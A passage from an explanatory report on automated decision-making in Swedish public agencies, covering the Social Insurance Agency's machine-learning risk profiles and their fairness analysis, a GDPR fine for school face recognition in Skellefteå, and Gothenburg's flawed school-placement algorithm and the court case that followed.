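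It was also unclear who was responsible for automated decisions at the Tax Agency, and the auditors recommended that the agency clarify this. They asked the Social Insurance Agency to keep working on clear records of how its software handled each case.

In February 2021 the government welcomed the audit but took little new action. The auditors wanted it to instruct the Agency for Digital Government to develop guidance on automated decisions. The government declined because it considered the agency best placed to judge what support other agencies needed. It left the remaining recommendations to its regular dialogue with the agencies and declared the matter closed. The constitution committee stressed that automated decisions must be correct and proposed no further action.

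### Risk profiles at the Social Insurance Agency

Three of the 13 agencies used AI to select cases for checking or to classify information, neither of which counted as making a decision. The auditors recommended that the Social Insurance Agency continue to introduce checks based on risk profiles in parental benefit, although they warned that selecting people by personal characteristics can undermine equal treatment if the agency does not tell them how this affects the decision. An opposition member of parliament asked what the government would do to make sure the agency followed the recommendations. The social insurance minister's reply, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och beivrande av fusk* (Shekarabi, 2020), referred to a new target for reducing incorrect payments and to extra money for the agency.

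The agency already had a risk profile for a different benefit, temporary parental benefit, which compensates parents who miss work to care for a sick child. Since 2013 it had used machine learning to give applicants risk scores, and investigators examined those with the highest scores. In 2018 the Inspectorate for Social Insurance (ISF), which supervises the agency, concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected this conclusion and questioned the inspectorate's method. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal.

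On 27 November 2024, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an investigation of the model, which Lighthouse Reports described in *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*. For three years, the agency had refused nearly all their requests for information, including requests for figures from its own annual reports. The inspectorate eventually gave the journalists the data behind the 2018 report.

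The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The agency had picked 1,047 of them at random, and the model had selected the other 5,082 from about 978,000 applicants. The random cases show roughly what applicants were like overall and how often they made mistakes. Lighthouse Reports compared them with the model's selection in several ways, three of which appear in the table. A figure of 2 means the rate for the first group was twice that for the second.

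| Groups compared | Selected by the model | Selected despite no mistake | Mistake found when selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | 3.31 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below / above median income | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence of unfairness is clearest for women. In the random sample, they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often, and investigators found mistakes slightly less often among the women it selected than among the men. Investigators found mistakes somewhat more often among selected members of the other three groups, so the agency could argue that the model had some basis for selecting them. But each group made up a larger share of the people selected than of those with mistakes in the random sample. Statisticians disagree about which of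 these measures is the right test of fairness, and a model often cannot satisfy all of them.

The model selected about one applicant in 200, so the absolute risk was small. The data were seven years old, and the journalists never saw the model or the information it used. They could not check combinations of characteristics, such as women with a foreign background.

The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that being selected is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision, and that its models were more accurate than random selection. The first argument is weak because investigations delayed payments and left some parents without money for basic necessities. The agency had also designed its own test for equal treatment, which would make little sense if selection did no harm.

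That test was lenient. A group was examined more closely only if its share of the selected cases was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports calculated that the model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. The model passed when the journalists applied the test to the 2017 data.

They also questioned the agency's estimate that parents deliberately defrauded it of SEK 800 million a year through this benefit. Caseworkers had checked a random sample and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20 per cent of applications. The agency then counted every application with two or more such days as fraud, without investigating intent. Under this rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud. With a threshold of four days, the figure would have been just over 6 per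 cent. Nobody knows the true share, and it cannot be inferred from low conviction rates, because intent is hard to prove.

Amnesty International called on the agency to stop using the system immediately. In June 2025 the Data Protection Authority opened an inspection, citing the Lighthouse Reports article in its opening letter. The agency withdrew the profile that summer, during the inspection. It told Computer Weekly that it wanted to assess whether the profile complied with the EU's AI Act. It also said it had no plans to bring the profile back because it now received absence data from employers. In *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the Data Protection Authority closed the case on 18 November because the processing had stopped, without ruling on whether the model had been lawful.

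The agency still uses risk profiles. In May 2025 it told the government that they were effective against benefit fraud and that it used machine learning to develop them only to a limited extent. Its next report, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), describes a profile that compares sickness benefit payments with employers' monthly wage declarations. A person who receives both benefit and wages for the same period may be selected for a check. The agency was also testing a profile aimed at a small group that it believed was responsible for most deliberate incorrect payments. This pilot had led to larger repayment claims and a higher share of police reports than the agency's ordinary checks. The agency said that the AI Act's ban on social scoring restricts the information it can use in such profiles.

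## Two school cases: face recognition in Skellefteå and placements in Gothenburg

The Data Protection Authority closed its inspection of the Social Insurance Agency's risk profile without deciding whether the model was lawful. Six years earlier, it had been much firmer in a far smaller case, when a school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, used face recognition to take attendance. In Gothenburg, a new placement system sent children to schools across the river. A parent there went to court instead, but never got a ruling on the software.

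### Face recognition at a school in Skellefteå

In 2018 one class at Anderstorp, a municipal upper secondary school, tried using face recognition to take attendance for three weeks. Kaun and Taranu name the Nordic IT company Tieto as the municipality's partner. A camera filmed the 22 pupils as they entered the classroom, and software compared the pictures with photographs the school had registered in advance. The school kept the images and names on an offline computer in a locked cupboard. Guardians gave explicit consent, and pupils who did not want to take part could have their attendance taken in the usual way.

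The software only recorded who was present, but the school must normally tell guardians about unexcused absence the same day, and must also report it to the agency that pays student aid.

The municipality's upper secondary school board wanted to save time. It estimated that recording attendance took ten minutes per lesson and that face recognition would save 17,280 hours a year at this one school. That equals almost 104,000 lessons a year, or nearly 600 every school day, so the estimate was probably far too high. The board also argued that the manual records contained errors and that face recognition was the best method it had tested. It noted in its own project document that a headscarf could make the identification fail.

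The authority learned of the trial from the media. In August 2019 it issued its decision, *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (Datainspektionen, 2019). The GDPR has no exemption for pilots, so the trial had to meet the same requirements as a permanent system.

The authority accepted that schools have a legal basis for recording attendance, but found no explicit legal support for using biometric data to do it. The GDPR bans public authorities from using such data to identify people unless an exception applies. The authority considered the intrusion large, even though the trial was short and involved few pupils, because a camera was collecting sensitive data about children in their everyday surroundings. Schools can take attendance in less intrusive ways, so the method was disproportionate to its purpose.

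The board's main defence was consent. Under the GDPR consent must be voluntary, which is unlikely when there is a clear imbalance between a public authority and the person consenting. Pupils depend on their school for grades, student aid and their chances of further study or work, and the school imposes attendance checks on them. The authority distinguished attendance checks from school photographs, for which a government inquiry had thought consent could work.

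*Facial recognition*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, objected that it must surely be possible to give valid consent to a school pilot like this. The objection has some force, since a pupil who declined lost nothing obvious. But valid consent would not have made the trial lawful, because the requirement to collect no more data than necessary applies even when people consent.

Kaun and Taranu wrote that the school had not documented an impact assessment. The board had a written risk assessment, but it concluded that no special assessment was needed because guardians had agreed, the equipment was offline and the data were not secret. The authority found that the document did not assess the risks to pupils' rights or whether the method was proportionate. The board had also failed to consult the authority before starting. In the legal commentary *Sanktionsavgift för skola som använde ansiktsigenkänning*,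 Jan Melander (2019) thought the board could have avoided a fine by doing so.

The fine, the first in Sweden under the GDPR, was SEK 200,000, or 2 per cent of the SEK 10 million maximum for a public authority. The data protection authority counted the sensitive data and the pupils' dependence on the school against the board, and the short trial and small class in its favour. It also issued a warning because the board was considering using face recognition again. The municipality's IT strategist, Tommy Lindmark, was surprised by the decision and complained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Facial Recognition Technology Creates a Fine Mess in Sweden* that legislation and technology were not keeping pace with each other.

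Skellefteå appealed, arguing that participation was voluntary and that pupils and parents had given their full consent. In June 2021 the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm rejected this argument and upheld the fine, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021). The municipality could still try to appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court.

### How one distance rule moves many children

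Kaun and Taranu gave the Gothenburg case only a few lines, based on a newspaper report from spring 2020. They wrote that the city's algorithm had considered only the straight-line distance to a school, not the geography or travel time. They added that parents often complain about automated placements. In Uppsala, parents had developed their own algorithm in 2018 that they believed would be fairer, but the city board never considered it.

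A placement system has to divide a fixed number of places among children who may want the same ones. The Education Act gives priority to the parents' choice of school, unless this would deprive another child of a place near home. The Act does not define "near home", so each municipality sets its own criteria. The administrative court in Gothenburg (Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg, 2024) explained in a later case that a municipality may not prefer children only because they live closest to a school, but must also consider how far they live from other schools.

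Many municipalities therefore use relative proximity, which gives priority to the children whose journey would lengthen most if they had to go to another school. Kaun and Taranu oversimplified when they wrote that Swedish school selection was based solely on this measure. Stenungsunds kommun, a municipality north of Gothenburg, considers special reasons first, then relative proximity, and then absolute distance, siblings and a lottery.

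An invented example shows what happens if the distances are wrong. Southside and Northside are schools on opposite banks of a river, each with two free places. Four children live on the south bank and want to go to Southside. Ada and Bo live directly across the river from Northside but far from the only bridge. Cilla and David live near the bridge.

| Children (invented) | To Southside | To Northside, straight line | To Northside, on foot |
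|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Bo | 2 km | 1 km | 6 km |
| Cilla and David | 2 km | 4 km | 4 km |

On foot, Northside is four kilometres farther than Southside for Ada and Bo, and two kilometres farther for Cilla and David, so Ada and Bo should get the places at Southside. But the software measures distance in a straight line, which makes Northside a kilometre closer than Southside for Ada and Bo, so it sends them to Northside and gives the Southside places to Cilla and David.

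All four placements have changed, although the straight line gives the wrong distance for only two of the children. Cilla's and David's parents got the school they asked for and have no reason to suspect a mistake. The city cannot simply move Ada and Bo to Southside, because it is full. With more schools, more placements change, because each child who loses a place takes one somewhere else.

### The placements of April 2020 and the audit

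Charlotta Kronblad, who researches digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg, was one of the parents affected and the plaintiff in the case, which she later studied as a researcher. She describes it in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), edited by Simon Vinge, the union economist who had asked Trelleborg how its software worked, and Maja Fjaestad. Her account is that of a party to the dispute, but the city's own auditors confirmed much of it.

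Gothenburg published the placements online on 30 April 2020. In earlier years, administrators had used spreadsheets to place the children, and nearly everyone from Kronblad's son's primary school had gone on to the same lower secondary school. This time his class was split among eight schools. About a hundred children from Majorna, near the centre, got places at Lindholmen, which is close on a map but across the river. To get there, they would have had to take a tram, a bus and a boat.

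In early summer the school administration admitted that it had ignored the city's own limit of eight kilometres between home and school. It offered to correct the placements of the 450 children who had to travel further than that. Ada and Bo, with their six-kilometre walk, would not have qualified. The offer helped in the most extreme cases but did not correct the distance rule.

In March 2021, the auditors confirmed that the system used straight-line distances, and found that headteachers and the software's developers had warned the administration about this. The system also took too little account of parents' wishes and had the wrong address for some schools. The auditors also found serious shortcomings in communication with the politicians responsible for schools.

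The administration made only spot checks before sending out the decisions. According to the auditors, it was worried that staff might be tempted to alter individual placements. That is a reasonable concern if the aim is to treat everyone alike, but limiting the checks also meant that nobody looked for obvious mistakes. Staff should have referred to a supervisor any placements that went against parents' wishes, but they did not. The person who formally made the decisions had not seen them.

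The number of children who ended up at the wrong school is uncertain. Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022), the announcement of a seminar on Kronblad's research, reports more than 1,000 out of 12,000 placements. Kronblad's chapter mentions hundreds in some places and thousands in another. An exact figure is hard to give because, as she points out, the same applications can produce many lawful combinations of placements.

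### Kronblad's case against the city

In May 2020 Kronblad asked the administrative court in Gothenburg for a legality review, which lets a municipality's residents challenge whether a decision was lawful. She chose this over appealing her son's placement because she wanted the court to declare the code unlawful, which would have required the city to redo all the placements.

She argued that the decisions were fully automated, which the law did not yet allow in municipalities, and that the city had used straight-line distances and disregarded parents' wishes. As evidence she submitted statistics on the placements and inferences from them about the software's rules. She had repeatedly asked for the code but received neither it nor a formal refusal, which she could have appealed. The radio journalist who wanted Trelleborg's code had successfully appealed such a refusal a few months earlier.

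The city replied that it had done its best to respect parents' wishes and that the software was only decision support, but it submitted no evidence. The court held that Kronblad had to disprove the city's claims and prove that software, rather than officials, had made the decisions. Her statistics were not enough, and she lost.

Kronblad appealed on the grounds that the court should have requested the material itself or shifted the burden of proof to the city. The administrative court of appeal refused leave to appeal. While her case was before the Supreme Administrative Court, the auditors published their report, and she submitted it as new evidence. That court also refused leave without giving reasons, as it is entitled to do, and no court ever examined the algorithm.

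In a 2024 article in *MIS Quarterly*, Kronblad, Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring argue that institutions, rather than technical complexity, hid the system. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, and anyone can understand why straight-line distance is a bad measure in a city with a river. In their account, the school administration first avoided learning about the problem by dismissing the warnings and not reviewing the results. It then concealed the system by withholding the code and describing the software as decision support. Finally, the courts denied that automation required them to handle evidence differently. The researchers call the misallocated places a social injustice and the lack of any remedy a legal one. Kronblad considers the legal injustice more serious, because some errors are inevitable when authorities use new technology.

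This explains well why a known error went uncorrected, but less well why parents found it hard to prove. Proving it was also hard because so many placements depended on one another. Even with the code, Kronblad would have needed every child's address and choices, and the number of places at each school, to work out where a particular child should have gone.

### Who should have to prove what

Kronblad proposes reversing the burden of proof in cases about algorithms, so that an authority must show its system is lawful. She also wants courts to be able to review the code itself, so that corrections don't depend on which parents know how to appeal.

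A smaller change could meet much of the same need. Kronblad lacked information, and a court can demand the rules and data from a municipality without reversing the burden of proof. If the burden were reversed, any resident with a suspicion could make a city prove that 12,000 connected placements were lawful, perhaps weeks before the start of term. If the city failed, children like Cilla and David could lose places that their families had planned around. It is also unclear when such a rule would apply. In Gothenburg the parties disagreed about whether software had made the decisions, so the court would have had to settle that question before deciding who had to prove it.

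A partial reversal of the burden of proof would avoid some of these problems. In Swedish discrimination cases, the burden moves to the defendant once the claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination. Under a similar rule, Kronblad's statistics might have been enough to make the city explain how it measured distance. A court would still have to decide what to do about thousands of children who had already started school.

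Case law has moved slightly in Kronblad's direction. She cites the Supreme Administrative Court's ruling HFD 2024 ref. 62 as an example of a municipality having to account for the information behind a decision under appeal. The ruling came too late for her own case, and a duty to provide information does not go as far as reversing the burden of proof.

In December 2025 the same court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen, 2025) stated that a court's own duty to investigate depends on the type of case, the relationship between the parties and the circumstances. When the Social Insurance Agency demands money back, the agency is mainly responsible for the investigation, because it starts the case and the decision burdens the person. Kronblad could point to the unequal relationship between a parent and a city, but in a legality review the resident starts the case.

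The question on which she lost also matters less now. Municipalities have been allowed to automate such decisions since July 2022, so proving that software made them no longer shows that they were unlawful. A parent in the same position today would have to prove which distance rule the software used, and would need the code, the city's documentation or many other families' placements to do it.
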